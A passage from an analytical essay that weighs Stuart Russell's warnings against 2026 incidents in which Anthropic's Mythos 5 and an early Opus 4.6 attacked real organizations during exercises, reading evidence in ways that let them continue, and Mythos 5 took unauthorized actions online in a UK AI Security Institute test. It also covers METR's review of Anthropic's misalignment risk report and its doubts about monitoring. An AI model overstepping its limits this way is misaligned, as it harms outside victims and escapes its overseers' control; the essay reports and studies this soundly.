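In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet was simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it had relied too heavily on the models' statements. Its researchers had restarted the Mythos 5 run from several points and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model wrote more often that it might do harm but mostly attacked anyway, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence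 in ways that let them continue.

This is the best support for Russell's view that AI systems already act against people. The victims were real, nobody had told the models to attack those organizations, and Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript for others to check. But people had told the models to carry out attacks and had falsely described their environment. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

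The incidents therefore fit the King Midas problem better than they fit Russell's claims about self-preservation. The models were instructed to find a hidden piece of information but weren't told which systems were off limits, and some pursued it in ways that harmed other people. The early Opus 4.6 had even tried to stop, which is the opposite of resisting shutdown.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time, so the 30% figure may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

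A better-isolated test environment would have prevented all four incidents, but not another one that summer. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### METR's review of catastrophic risk

None of these break-ins came close to a catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has studied whether such behavior could lead to one. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the danger from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally.

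In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document. METR examined that estimate in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October.

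METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. But it found the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples omitted from the public version also made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

METR agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This reasoning counts against any suggestion that current models are already out of control in the sense Russell fears most. It also means the risk will grow as models become more capable, unless the safeguards and training improve enough to compensate. Russell has argued something close to this since 2019.
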